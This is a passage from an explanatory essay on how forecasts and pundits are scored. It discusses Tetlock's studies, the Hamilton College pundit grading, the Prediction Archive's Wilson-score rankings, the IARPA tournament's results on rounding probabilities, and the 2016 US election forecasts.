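Tetlock adjusted his scores to address the complaints. Allowing for how hard the questions were helped both groups, but the hedgehogs didn't catch up. He also allowed for disputes over what had happened, but foxes and hedgehogs disputed outcomes about equally often. He gave extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, but no reasonable bonus made up for the hedgehogs' bold failures. Changes that favoured experts who said they had erred on the safe side didn't close the gap either. Credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because they had more misses to explain, but only an implausibly large amount of credit closed the gap.

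A simple way to give credit for a near miss is to count the outcome as a value between 0 and 1, much as Mandel and Barnes did with Canadian intelligence forecasts whose outcomes were unclear. The scores below, for the expert who gave a break-up a 90 per cent chance and a rival who gave it 10 per cent, show why the amount of credit matters.

| Outcome counted as | Expert who said 90% | Rival who said 10% |
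|---|---|---|
| 0 (it didn't happen) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

A credit of 0.5 for Canada nearly breaking up gives the expert who was wrong the same score as the rival who was right. With a credit of 0.9, the expert gets a perfect score, and the rival, who said that Canada would probably hold together, scores badly. The same adjustment raises the score of a forecast of a war or a crash if someone is willing to say that the event nearly happened.

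Partial credit also changes the records of people who grade themselves openly. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes its predictions for the coming year and marks them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48 per cent if only full hits count, or 57 per cent if each partial hit earns half a point. The report publishes both figures, so readers can see how much of the record depends on partial credit. If it also gave half a point to every miss, on the grounds that the event might still happen, the figure would be 74 per cent.

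### Why commentators avoid numbers

Tetlock complains that pundits sound as if they are taking risks when they are not. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Tetlock Wisdom*, he gives the example of a pundit who predicts that China will break into regional fiefdoms, but only if its leaders mishandle certain trade-offs, world growth stalls for a long time, and other conditions are met. With enough conditions attached, the pundit can explain almost any outcome. Tetlock argues that commentators dismiss numbers as "artificially precise" because numbers would remove that protection.

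*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) adds that a prediction of what "might happen", all else equal, is hard to falsify. All else is never equal outside a laboratory, and "might happen" can mean any probability from 10 to 90 per cent. Forecasters who use it therefore have even more room to choose a flattering meaning afterwards than those who say "a real possibility".

Others reply that audiences don't hold commentary to this standard. The economist Robin Hanson, who writes Overcoming Bias, suspects that people know what pundits are doing and don't much mind. He thinks they read bold forecasts mainly to associate themselves with impressive people, and care about failures only when other people notice them. If he is right, pundits would gain little from giving numbers, even if doing so had no downside.

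Some defenders think hedgehogs are useful in ways that scores don't measure. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank's clients. The fund managers he dealt with consulted several forecasters to learn the range of opinion as well as the average. He and Armstrong describe this as talking to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one. On this account, a hedgehog who drifts towards the consensus becomes useless. A hedgehog also can't admit to playing a part, since clients ignore a forecaster who says, "I don't think this is really likely but you should think about it". Kay (2016), in *Teams of foxes make the best forecasts, but expert hedgehogs can help*, also thinks governments and businesses may have good reason to keep preferring a hedgehog's narrative.

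This argument justifies listening to hedgehogs but gives little reason to believe any of them. It helps a fund manager who can afford six forecasters, but not a television viewer who hears only one. A client who uses a hedgehog to learn what might go wrong still needs someone else to estimate how likely it is.

The economist John Cochrane argued instead that hedgehogs understand causes, so they should be good at conditional forecasts of the form "if the government does this, that will follow". He said Tetlock's study failed to capture this skill. Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner summarise his argument in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). Conditional forecasts are hard to check because nobody can score one when the condition never arises.

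Another excuse is that the expert was trying to influence events, not to be accurate. Tetlock looked into this, and LeCompte reports that the motive seemed unrelated to how accurate the experts were or to whether they were hedgehogs or foxes.

### Grading what pundits said

Tetlock could score the forecasts that experts gave in answer to his questions, but the public hears different ones. He argued that audiences lack the time to check pundits' records, so they judge pundits by fame, job titles and the amount of detail in their stories. An independent body that kept score would help audiences, but it would have to grade statements that were not made to be scored.

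Five students in a public policy course at Hamilton College in New York tried to grade public predictions and released the results in 2011. For *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues drew 25 people at random from 22 widely read columnists and 36 regular guests on the three big networks' Sunday talk shows. They later added the columnist George Will because he was so prominent. The sample included politicians such as Nancy Pelosi and Hillary Clinton as well as journalists. For each person, they reviewed about 20 randomly chosen columns, or every television appearance up to a limit of 20, from September 2007 to December 2008. According to the Hamilton College summary, the total was 472 predictions.

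To handle vague wording, the students compiled a dictionary that rated each predictive word from 1 (will not happen) to 5 (will happen), with 3 for a hedge. When they met a new word, they averaged their ratings of it. They dropped predictions they judged untestable and conditional predictions whose condition never came true. Two analysts coded each commentator separately and then agreed on a final list.

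The students gave a commentator one point for leaning the right way, subtracted one for leaning the wrong way and gave none for a hedge. They then divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten.

| Commentator | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Score | Right, leaving out hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Krugman | 15 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 | 94% |
| George Will | 18 | 14 | 16 | 0.8 | 56% |
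| Sam Donaldson | 7 | 9 | 9 | −0.8 | 44% |
| Lindsey Graham | 13 | 27 | 1 | −3.4 | 33% |
| Cal Thomas | 1 | 14 | 0 | −8.7 | 7% |

By the students' statistical test, six of the 26 did better than a coin flip, four did worse, and the other 16 did not differ significantly from a coin flip. The students concluded that "prognosticators are no better than a coin flip".

That conclusion depends on how the test treated hedges. It counted each one as a failure to be right, although the score itself treated a hedge as neutral. Of the four commentators who came out worse than a coin, only Graham and Thomas are clearly worse when hedges are left out. Will was right more often than wrong when he committed himself, and a coin would do at least that well about 30 per cent of the time. Sam Donaldson, an ABC journalist, got 7 out of 16, which is also an ordinary result for a coin. The students' profiles of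 the 26 commentators list 436 predictions, of which 229 were right, 130 wrong and 77 hedged. The commentators were right 53 per cent of the time if hedges count as failures, and 64 per cent if hedges are left out.

Counts of the successful pundits vary. Hamilton College's *Welcome to beat the press* says that nine of the 26 beat a coin toss, but that is the number who scored above 5, the students' cut-off for "good". Three of the nine did not pass the statistical test.

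A coin flip was also a weak benchmark. The students admitted that many predictions by the best scorers were easy. The columnist Maureen Dowd, for example, predicted that the United States would have a huge number of troops in Iraq for a long time. A better benchmark would be a rule such as "things will stay as they are", which beat Tetlock's experts just as always forecasting "no tornado" had beaten Finley. Many of the other predictions were about the 2008 election. Senator Graham, a friend and adviser of John McCain, repeatedly predicted in different words that McCain would win, so he was marked wrong many times for one result. Democrats such as Pelosi and Senator Chuck Schumer gained from the same result. Liberals still led when the students removed the predictions about the November election, but the students were reluctant to assume that this would hold in other years.

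The study left out most vague speakers, because the students replaced anyone who had made fewer than five testable predictions with another name from the list. The columnists Kathleen Parker and Clarence Page narrowly qualified, with six each. Mike Huckabee, then a presidential candidate, "talked prolifically, but made very few testable predictions", and had ten. Most of the remaining predictions were flat claims that something would or would not happen. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tetlock's picture of pundits hiding behind conditions, because the students had already discarded many of the predictions he was complaining about. Confidently worded claims could also be untestable, such as Dowd's "Obama will never be at his best around Hillary".

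The study also bears on Cochrane's claim. Conditional predictions were wrong slightly more often than others, even though the students kept only those whose condition had come true. The difference was about a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, which is little evidence for or against the claim.

Commentators who knew they were being scored this way would have an incentive to exaggerate. A pundit who thinks an event has a 55 per cent chance expects 0.1 points from saying it will happen and none from saying it could go either way. The best strategy is always to predict the likelier outcome, however slight its lead. The percentage of correct forecasts was a bad score for weather forecasters for the same reason. The score also treats "probably" and "definitely" alike. The students rated the words from 1 to 5, so they could have converted the ratings into rough probabilities and used a proper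 score, but the result would then have depended on how students with a dictionary interpreted words like "probably".

### The Prediction Archive

The Hamilton students read transcripts by hand, which limited them to 26 people over 16 months. The Prediction Archive, a public database, covers far more by using AI to find tens of thousands of predictions made over many decades and grade them against what happened. Besides economists and bloggers, it includes the investor Warren Buffett and the geopolitical commentator Peter Zeihan. In *The Prediction Archive*, Tabarrok (2026), an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tyler Cowen, was surprised to learn that he was the database's highest-ranked individual.

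The Archive ranks people by their Wilson score, which allows for how many predictions they have made. A person's hit rate is an estimate of how often they tend to be right, and the estimate is shaky if it rests on only a few cases. In its usual form for rankings, the Wilson score is the low end of the plausible range around the hit rate. With *h* for the hit rate, *n* for the number of predictions and *z* set at 1.96 for a 95 per cent range, it is

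[*h* + *z*²/2*n* − *z* √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The table shows what this does to three invented commentators.

| Commentator | Right | Hit rate | Wilson score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes few predictions | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.60 |
| Makes many predictions | 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.71 |
| Makes many easy predictions | 190 of 200 | 95% | 0.91 |

Someone with nine correct predictions out of ten ranks below someone with 80 out of 100, because luck could more easily explain the shorter record. Tabarrok reports real cases of this. Caplan had a better hit rate than Tabarrok but had made fewer predictions, while Cowen had made many more and was only somewhat less accurate.

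The formula accounts for luck but not for how difficult the predictions were. The third commentator ranks first by a wide margin but may have predicted only things that nobody doubted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a 100 per cent hit rate is unimpressive. It proposes comparing forecasters with each other. That works when they answer the same questions, as on Metaculus, but pundits choose their own subjects. The formula also assumes that the predictions are independent, so a columnist who predicted the same election result in 30 columns would appear to have a long record.

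The ranking therefore depends heavily on what the software accepts as a prediction. Tabarrok noticed that some of the statements it had picked out seemed to be about current events, and he advised readers to treat the numbers with caution. If the AI counts a description of the present, such as a remark that inflation is a serious problem, as a forecast, it will usually mark it correct, which raises the rank of anyone who writes about the news. Tabarrok doesn't explain how the Archive handles vague claims, and the choice could matter as much as it did at Hamilton. If the AI discards them, a pundit can protect a good record by being vague whenever the outcome is in doubt. If it grades them, it has to decide what a phrase like "serious trouble ahead" meant, and a generous reading will count a vague claim as correct.

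A hit rate also ignores how much doubt a commentator expressed. Suppose one commentator says "60 per cent" ten times and is right about six, while another says "certainly" ten times and is also right about six. Their hit rates and Wilson scores are identical, but the first has the better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.40.

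## The forecasting tournament that tested what rounding costs

Tetlock's first study surveyed experts who had nothing at stake in their answers. For his next one, he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting competition, which produced enough scored probabilities to test whether exact numbers are worth the effort.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015. According to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*, the tournament aimed to make intelligence forecasts more accurate, precise and timely. Five research teams recruited people to forecast world events and sent their pooled forecasts to an independent evaluator every day. IARPA set the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January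 2012.

Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. A government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, reports that the team beat the benchmark, the plain average of a control group's forecasts, by about 70 per cent. That was more than the other four teams' improvements combined.

According to the case study, intelligence analysts may be reluctant to give numerical forecasts that others can score, and anonymity made it easier for forecasters to take that risk. Fear of blame would explain the reluctance, but the case study also notes that analysts rarely have training in quantitative thinking.

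### Training, teams and superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the project ran inside the tournament. The project randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The project paid its forecasters $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy, and displayed the best scores on leader boards.

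Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over the four years.

At the end of each year the project gave the title "superforecaster" to its top 2 per cent of performers. It put the first 60 into five elite teams for the second year. The table gives average Brier scores from that year, halved to match the one-term version, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

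| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained individuals were in the last. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if luck had put them in the top 2 per cent, and this is good evidence of lasting skill. It doesn't show how much of their lead came from the people themselves and how much from working in elite teams, because the project didn't randomly assign half of them to work alone.

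The project's pooled forecasts were more accurate still. Its formula gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50 per cent to allow for the different evidence forecasters had seen. Squaring the odds, for instance, turns 70 per cent (7 to 3) into about 84 per cent (49 to 9). *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that with such methods intelligent lay people were 30 per cent more accurate than professional intelligence analysts, some of whom had classified information. The work it cites for this studied the agencies' internal prediction market, so the figure doesn't show how the volunteers compare with written intelligence reports.

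### Rounding numbers to imitate words

IARPA (2017) opened the project's data to the public. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how the forecasters' scores changed when their numbers were made less exact. They included only yes-or-no questions and people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a year, which left 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

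They divided the range from 0 to 100 per cent into bins and moved each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. The bins represented four ways in which intelligence reports have expressed likelihood:

- Two bins represent phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a claim is more likely true than false. Forecasts become 25 or 75 per cent.
- Three bins represent low, moderate and high confidence. Forecasts become about 17, 50 or 83 per cent.
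- Seven equal bins represent the chart of terms printed in estimates from 2007.
- Seven unequal bins represent the current official scale in Directive 203, on which "likely" (55–80 per cent) becomes 67.5.

Forecaster B from the first section, whose Brier score was 0.15, shows how rounding does damage. Of the 60 events B put at 10 per cent, 6 happened, and of the 40 at 60 per cent, 24 did. With two bins, the 10s become 25 and the 60s become 75, and the sum of squared gaps is

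6 × 0.5625 + 54 × 0.0625 + 24 × 0.0625 + 16 × 0.5625 = 17.25.

Dividing by 100 gives 0.1725, which is 15 per cent worse. B still separates the events into the same two groups, so discrimination hasn't changed. The entire loss comes from miscalibration, because events that B now gives 25 per cent happen only 10 per cent of the time.

| Scale | 10% becomes | 60% becomes | B's Brier score | Change |
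|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | 10% | 60% | 0.1500 | – |
| Official seven terms | 12.5% | 67.5% | 0.1526 | 1.8% worse |
| Three bins | 16.7% | 50% | 0.1567 | 4.4% worse |
| Two bins | 25% | 75% | 0.1725 | 15% worse |

Rounding can also reduce discrimination. A forecaster who gives some events 55 per cent and others 95 tells us something about which are likelier, but rounding into two bins turns both forecasts into 75.

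The loss from rounding shrinks quickly as the bins get narrower. Forecasting *p* when the correct probability is *q* raises the expected Brier score by (*p* − *q*)². If a well-calibrated forecaster's numbers are spread evenly over a bin of width *w*, rounding them to the midpoint produces errors spread evenly from −*w*/2 to *w*/2, with an average square of *w*²/12. The expected loss is therefore 0.021 with two bins, 0.009 with three and 0.0017 with seven. With steps of five percentage points it is 0.0002, which would be very hard to detect in 380 questions.

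### What rounding cost in the tournament

For each question, Friedman and colleagues calculated how much rounding worsened a group's average score. The table gives the mean change across all questions, with the median in brackets.

| Group | Average Brier score | Official seven terms | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
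| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding reduced accuracy in every case. Rounding to two bins reduced it a great deal even for the weakest group, so a report that says only "we judge" omits information that its writers probably had. The figures for three bins apply to confidence levels only if analysts use them as probabilities, as Friedman and colleagues think many do.

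The figures for superforecasters are so large partly because the change is measured as a percentage. If a superforecaster gives 1 per cent to an event that doesn't happen, the forecast scores 0.0001. Rounding it to 25 per cent raises the score to 0.0625, an increase of more than 60,000 per cent. If an untrained forecaster's score rises by the same amount from 0.20, the increase is about 31 per cent. A few questions that superforecasters found easy can therefore greatly raise their average percentage increase. The 562 per cent can't apply to their average score, since it would turn 0.093 into about 0.62, and no forecast of 25 or 75 per cent can score worse than 0.5625. The medians are a better guide, and they still show that superforecasters lose the most.

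For forecasters as a whole, rounding to the official scale worsened scores by 0.7 per cent, or about 0.001 on a score of 0.153. The gap between untrained individuals and superforecasters was 0.096. Who makes the forecast therefore matters far more than whether the answer is "likely" or 63 per cent, provided that readers know what "likely" means. But those who favour precision can reply that the scale does more harm to the scores of better forecasters, and that writing a number takes no extra effort.

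### Small steps near 0 and 100

Exact numbers mattered most for very likely and very unlikely events. When Friedman and colleagues used seven equal bins, rounding made superforecasters' scores 1.8 per cent worse on average for forecasts near 50 per cent, but 85.8 per cent worse for forecasts below 15 or above 85. This explains why the official scale served them much better than the equal bins did. Its outermost categories cover only 1 to 5 and 95 to 99 per cent, so it doesn't turn a 2 per cent forecast into 7. (Mellers and Tetlock's 2019 chapter prints the superforecasters' loss with equal bins as 10.4 per cent, but Mellers, in *Returns to Precision*, a set of slides, gives the same 40.4 as the journal article.)

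Other forecasters were less reliable at the extremes. Rounding their forecasts below 15 or above 85 per cent to seven equal bins improved the median score by 0.5 per cent and the median log score by 7.5 per cent. Many of them had presumably said 0 or 100 too readily, and rounding protected them from the worst penalties.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer made forecasts significantly less accurate. It averaged 6.1 per question, but was above seven for 42 per cent of questions. Individual superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, or steps of roughly ten percentage points, while a typical ordinary forecaster was nearer four. In the tournament's last two years, though, forecasters used an average of 30 different probabilities each, according to Mellers and colleagues.

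This doesn't prove that the extra numbers were noise. A small loss from rounding reaches statistical significance only over many forecasts, and the forecasters who had answered more questions did tend to have higher figures. The results set a minimum for how finely people can judge probabilities. They support steps of about ten points for the best forecasters, but don't show whether 63 per cent is any better than 65.

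People who had training or worked in teams could make finer distinctions. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no detectable difference once Friedman and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Kent's "poets" would therefore have a weak case for avoiding numbers, at least among people willing to join a forecasting tournament.

### Limits of the rounding study

All the tournament's forecasters gave numbers, which Friedman and colleagues later rounded to simulate verbal forecasts. This made sense because nobody can score a real "high confidence" without knowing whether the writer meant 70 per cent or 90. But their method assumes that readers take each term to mean the middle of its official range. The climate panel's readers often didn't, so real words probably lose more accuracy than the table suggests. On the other hand, people might form different judgements when they have to answer in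 words, and only an experiment that randomly assigns them to words or numbers can test that.

The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. The results held for both shorter and longer forecasts, so easy last-minute predictions don't explain them. But we can't extend the results to forecasts of the next decade, for which even superforecasters might not benefit from using more than two or three steps.

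The forecasters were also volunteers, about 83 per cent of them men and 74 per cent American citizens. Friedman and colleagues expect professionals to gain more from exact numbers, since they have more practice and more time to revise. That is plausible, but professionals also have careers to protect, and the Canadian analysts' numbers were too cautious.

Finally, IARPA accepted only questions about the future that judges could later settle. The study therefore measures how much accuracy forecasters lose by being vague about the likelihood of a clearly defined event. It doesn't measure how well people estimate present facts, such as whether a fugitive is in a certain house. Exact numbers also wouldn't have helped the Polymarket traders who disagreed about what counted as a "permanent" peace.

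### Adding noise instead of rounding

Rounding sometimes improves a forecast by accident. If somebody says 72 per cent and the event happens, rounding to 75 gives a better score. These accidents largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, but in one person's record of 30 forecasts they can hide any trend. Very coarse rounding also moves every forecast towards 50 per cent, which improves the scores of people who do worse than guessing.

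Contributors to online forecasting forums have suggested adding random noise to the forecasts instead. The noise changes the odds rather than the percentage. One unit doubles or halves the odds, so a forecast of 80 per cent (4 to 1) moves to about 89 or 67 per cent, while 99 per cent moves only to about 99.5 or 98. This fits the tournament's results, in which a difference of a few points mattered more near the ends of the scale. A computer adds noise of a chosen size to every forecast, scores the results, repeats this many times and averages the scores. It then increases the noise until the average score becomes clearly worse. If a small amount of noise does this, the forecaster's numbers were finely judged.

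The average score then worsens smoothly as the noise grows, without the jumps that rounding produces, but someone still has to decide how much worse counts as clearly worse. The result also depends on the scoring rule. A 5 per cent forecast for an event that happened has a Brier score of 0.903. One unit of noise moves the forecast to either 9.5 or 2.6 per cent, which improves the average Brier score to 0.884. The same noise slightly worsens the average log score, from 3.00 to 3.01. Because noise always worsens the average log score, the log score is the safer choice for this test.

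Both methods measure how much information a record of forecasts contains. Neither can show whether an individual forecast was well founded, since a careful estimate of 63 per cent and a wild guess of 63 per cent get the same score.

### Officials who read the numbers

Some objections to numbers concern how people behave when they read or write them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested these objections in two experiments that randomly assigned people to words or numbers. The participants were 407 national security officials, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel, and 3,017 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

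The first experiment tested the concern that numbers give a false impression of rigour and so encourage leaders to act rashly. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to aid local forces. In one version of the rescue, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a compound in Syria and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read that these chances were 65 and 80 per cent. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported the mission and how strongly they favoured waiting for more information.

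Numbers made people more cautious. Among the online participants, they lowered support by an average of 0.45 points across all the scenarios. In a group of 199 officials who saw only the rescue scenario, numbers lowered support from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised willingness to wait from 3.14 to 4.11. In the main group of 208 officials, support fell by only 0.10 points across all the scenarios, which could easily be chance. No scenario gave consistent evidence that numbers made people more eager to act.

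It is less clear why numbers had this effect. Readers who see 65 and 80 per cent can multiply them and learn that the rescue has only a 52 per cent chance of succeeding, which is hard to do with "likely" and "very likely". But the words and numbers may also have meant different things. An earlier review of how people interpret such words, which Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, puts "likely" at 69 per cent, "very likely" at 85 and "unlikely" at 16. The chance of harming civilians was given as 35 per cent to participants who saw numbers and as "unlikely" to the others. All three differences make the mission look better when it is described in words, so some of the extra caution may have come from these differences in meaning rather than from the use of numbers. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether people had weighed the risks more carefully or simply disliked basing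 a decision on numbers.

### Officials who had to give the numbers

In the second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves. Thirty of the 35 questions were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Half the participants gave percentages and half chose from seven terms. To compare the two groups fairly, Friedman and colleagues replaced each term with the average of the percentages given within its range on that question, and replaced each percentage with the average for the range it fell in.

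People who answered in numbers were less accurate than those who answered in words. Their Brier scores were 14 per cent worse among the officials and 11 per cent worse among the online participants. The size of the gap depends on which probabilities the words are taken to mean. With the interpretations from the earlier review, the gap was 6 per cent for officials and 4 per cent for online participants. Numerical forecasts scored worse under every method that Friedman and colleagues tried.

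The main reason was overconfidence. Officials' answers averaged 26 points from 50 per cent when they used numbers, but 19 points when they used words. This may be because people giving numbers who feel nearly sure start from 100 per cent and come down only to 95, whereas those using words may settle for "very likely", which covers much lower probabilities.

The penalty came mostly from the weakest participants. Excluding the least accurate quarter of each sample shrank it to 5 per cent for officials and 3 per cent for online participants, and in the more accurate half it was no longer significant. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of the weakest participants. If using numbers worsens people's scores, dropping the worst scorers removes more of those who used numbers, which by itself shrinks the gap.

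Friedman's later study of NATO officials found about the same overconfidence in words as in numbers, so the penalty for using numbers may not be general. If it exists, it is larger than the loss from using the official scale, since rounding untrained tournament forecasters' numbers to the seven official terms made their scores only 0.5 per cent worse. An agency with untrained staff might then do better to ask for clearly defined words. But the participants in the 2017 experiment had no training or feedback, and in the tournament less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent, about as much as the officials lost by using numbers.

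## Election forecasts and whether a 71 per cent forecast can be wrong

The forecasters in IARPA's tournament answered enough questions for most of their luck to even out. American presidential elections happen only every four years, so there are very few results for judging forecasts of them. Much of the argument has been about the 2016 forecasts.

FiveThirtyEight, the statistician Nate Silver's website, finished the 2016 campaign giving Hillary Clinton a 71.4 per cent chance of winning and Donald Trump 28.6 per cent, according to Mic's *2016 election forecasters*. Mic also reported that the Upshot, a *New York Times* data blog, gave Trump 16 per cent. Drew Linzer put Trump's chances at about 12 per cent, as he recalled in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016). Another forecaster, who later wrote about the experience for the Center for Politics, gave Clinton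 98 per cent. The table scores these forecasts, and lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Chance given to Trump | Brier score | Log score | Brier, had Clinton won | Log, had Clinton won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 28.6% | 0.51 | 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| The Upshot | 16% | 0.71 | 1.83 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Votamatic | 12% | 0.77 | 2.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| The 98 per cent forecaster | 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
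| Anyone who said 50–50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

All four did worse than a coin flip, but not equally badly. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28.6 per cent chance of winning, about 14 times the 2 per cent implied by the 98 per cent forecast for Clinton. Someone who found the two forecasters equally believable before the election should therefore have favoured FiveThirtyEight by 14 to 1 afterwards. Someone who had favoured the 98 per cent forecaster by 10 to 1 should have ended up slightly preferring FiveThirtyEight. The gap between their log scores, 2.66, is the natural logarithm of the same ratio, 14.3. If Clinton had won, the result would have favoured the 98 per cent forecaster by only 1.4 to 1.

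This doesn't show that 28.6 per cent was the right probability. By the same arithmetic, someone who had been certain of a Trump victory for no good reason beats FiveThirtyEight by 3.5 to 1. A single result always favours whoever gave the highest probability to what happened, so it can't show whether FiveThirtyEight was well calibrated.

Counting correct calls would have ranked the forecasters differently. Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton Election Consortium's forecast, called 46 states and the District of Columbia correctly, more than anyone else in BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts*. FiveThirtyEight and almost every other forecaster got 45. Yet Wang later concluded that his forecast had badly understated the uncertainty.

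### Why the forecasts were so far apart

The forecasters used much the same polls and disagreed mainly about how wrong the polls could be. Suppose a candidate leads by two points and polling errors follow a bell curve. The candidate has a 98 per cent chance of winning if a typical error (one standard deviation) is one point, but a 72 per cent chance if it is three and a half points.

Polling errors also tend to be in the same direction across states. Suppose Trump needed three states and had a 20 per cent chance in each. He would win all three 0.8 per cent of the time if the errors were unrelated, but 20 per cent of the time if a single error affected all three equally.

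In an article for the Princeton Election Consortium, Wang traced his mistake to the value he chose for the error that all the polls might share. He set it too low when he set up the model in July, when it seemed a minor parameter. The Consortium's *Final Projections 2016* (2016) put Clinton ahead by 4.0 points in the national popular vote, plus or minus 0.6. She won it by 2.1. If the 0.6 was a standard error, a miss that large should happen less than twice in a thousand elections.

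### How voters read a win probability

A lead looks much larger as a probability of winning than as a share of the vote. Polls at 51 per cent to 49 suggest a close race, but the same lead can produce a forecast of 72 or 98 per cent. A reader who mistakes 72 per cent for a share of the vote will expect a landslide.

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which probabilistic forecasts made people more certain of the outcome, confused many of them and lowered turnout. It also found that forecasts were especially prominent in media with liberal audiences, so any loss of votes would probably fall more heavily on the liberal side. Experiments can show that the effect exists, but they are a weak guide to how many people forecasts have kept from voting in a real election.

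Numbers had made Friedman's national security officials more cautious or left them unchanged, while win probabilities made voters more certain. But officials who weren't given numbers saw words such as "likely", whereas voters who don't see a win probability usually see the candidates' poll shares, which make a contest look closer. The voter experiments are therefore a reason to replace win probabilities with the expected margin and its likely error, not with vague words.

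The 98 per cent forecaster went further and concluded in the Center for Politics article that marketing such probabilities to the general public is "at best a disservice". If readers take a 71 per cent forecast as a promise, any later defence of it will sound like an excuse.

### "We said there was a chance"

Critics of that defence think a probability is itself a hedge in the ordinary sense. Recht (2026) writes in *Qualitative Forecasts* that when things turn out badly, mathematical modellers too often lean on "we said there was a chance". They can always argue that the outcome lay within the uncertainty they had predicted, and that they therefore weren't wrong. Recht mainly worries that this stops modellers from learning, because if they never count a forecast as wrong, they have no reason to change the model.

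Recht is right about the logic, and FiveThirtyEight's defenders could truthfully say that events with a 29 per cent chance happen often. But this excuse gets weaker as the forecast probability rises, and few people would accept it from someone who had forecast 98 per cent.

Some forecasters admitted mistakes after the 2016 election, though they could have said that unlikely events sometimes happen. Linzer had written before the election that a Trump victory was possible but not likely. After the result he wrote "My forecast was wrong", and set out to find the reason. Wang named the parameter he had set badly. Both had given Trump a lower chance than FiveThirtyEight did, so they had more to explain. A forecaster who gave Clinton 71 per cent may also have made a mistake, but is under much less pressure to look for it.

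The usual reply to the charge that a 71 per cent forecast can't be wrong is that a record of many forecasts can be, even if a single forecast can't. If only 50 of a hundred forecasts made at 71 per cent come true, bad luck isn't a believable explanation, since a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in ten thousand times. This test can't refute a record of forecasts that said only "probably".

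Forecasters can also make their forecasts easier to prove wrong by publishing more than a chance of winning. A single election was enough to cast serious doubt on Wang's forecast of a 4.0-point margin, give or take 0.6.

### How many elections it would take

The reply works for rain, which a weather office can forecast hundreds of times a year. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, tested whether it works for presidents. (Westwood also worked on the turnout experiments.)

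They first compared a forecaster who picks the right winner 75 per cent of the time, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections, with a pundit who flips a coin. They assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes and that each election is independent of the last, which makes the comparison as quick as possible. After one election, there is a 37.5 per cent chance that the forecaster has the better record, a 12.5 per cent chance that the pundit does, and a 50 per cent chance that they are tied. It takes 24 elections, or 96 years, for the forecaster to be 95 per cent likely to be ahead. A forecaster who is right 95 per cent of the time needs 24 years, and one who is right 55 per cent of the time needs 2,236 years.

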